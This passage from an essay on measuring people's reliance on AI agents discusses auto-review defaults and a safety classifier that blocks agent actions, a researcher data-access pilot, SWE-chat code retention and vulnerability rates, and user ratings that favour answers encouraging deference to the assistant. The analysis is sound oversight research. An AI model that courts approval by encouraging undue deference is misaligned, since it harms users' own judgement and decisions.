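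Default settings also complicate these measurements. Some of the rise in automatic approval may have come from people changing a setting that had never suited them. On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made automatic review the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans. A classifier now checks each action and blocks those it flags as dangerous. A user who never opens the settings would have counted as supervising every action in July but not in September. The approval rate also means something different now, because people no longer see most of the routine requests they used to approve. A graph spanning that date would mostly show the effect of the new default.

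Models and users also change. Anthropic reports that the number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February 2026, and that the longest turns became shorter over roughly the same period. It suggests that new users and a return to ordinary work after the holidays may explain the shorter turns. Turn lengths alone can't show whether existing users had become more cautious.

Outside researchers can rarely investigate these possibilities, because a few companies hold most of the data. In 2026, Anthropic ran a pilot in which researchers from Stanford, Oxford and METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, designed their own studies, each covering about 250,000 conversations. They were free to publish unwelcome results, but they received only totals and descriptions of groups of conversations, and the data excluded customers on team and enterprise plans. To avoid repeated privacy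 reviews, the researchers tested their questions on WildChat, where they could read the conversations. Some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude data, because people use WildChat for more casual and creative tasks.

The pilot shows that companies can let outsiders ask the questions, but it doesn't let them check the labels against the conversations. That check matters when a company studies its own product. Anthropic concludes from its autonomy study that rules shouldn't require people to approve every action an agent takes. That conclusion may be right, but it also suits a company that sells agents, and outsiders can't repeat the analysis on the same records.

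### Missing outcomes and counterfactuals

Even a complete, fully labeled conversation usually lacks two of the three facts needed to score appropriate reliance. It doesn't show what the person would have done alone, and it often ends before they act. Sharma and colleagues therefore measure the "potential" for harm in most of their analysis. They found users who asked for the exact wording of romantic messages and seemed to send them unchanged. Usually the only evidence of what someone did is what they say later in the chat. Some users, for example, said they regretted sending a message that didn't sound like them.

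User ratings can't fill this gap. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, Sharma and colleagues found that those with moderate or severe potential for harm received a thumbs-up more often than average. People may like an answer that encourages them to defer to the assistant, and may rate it before they know the outcome.

Measures of success based on transcripts have a related weakness. Anthropic's study of expertise counted a session as a verified success if a model judged that the user had achieved their goal and there was firm evidence, such as passing tests, saved code or the user saying so. In sessions that produced code, managers scored slightly higher than software engineers. Anthropic suggests that managers may be good at directing an agent, but may also be more likely to tell it when they are satisfied. The measure would then understate the success of people who leave without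 saying anything.

SWE-chat comes closer to measuring an outcome because it links each session to the code the developer saved. When the agent wrote more than 99% of the saved code, developers kept 65% of everything it produced, compared with 56% when they wrote part of the code themselves. Baumann and colleagues say this could mean better output or less careful review. They also ran an automatic security scanner, which found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 added lines when the agent wrote nearly all the code and 0.15 when developers wrote part of it. This makes better output a less convincing explanation, although developers may have been building different things in the two cases, and a single rule about configuration files produced a third of the scanner's findings.

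It is harder to determine what people would have done without the assistant, because nobody observed that work. The offloading score has the same limitation. For its part of the pilot, METR had Claude estimate how long each task would have taken without AI, and found that such estimates correlated with the times developers had needed in an earlier study. The correlation shows that Claude can tell long tasks from short ones, but all its estimates could still be double the true times.

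A company could measure some effects directly by randomly assigning new users to different settings. For example, it could start half of them with manual approval and half with automatic review, then compare what each group later undid or repaired. Both groups' finished work would still need the same independent check, because people who review less may also notice fewer mistakes.
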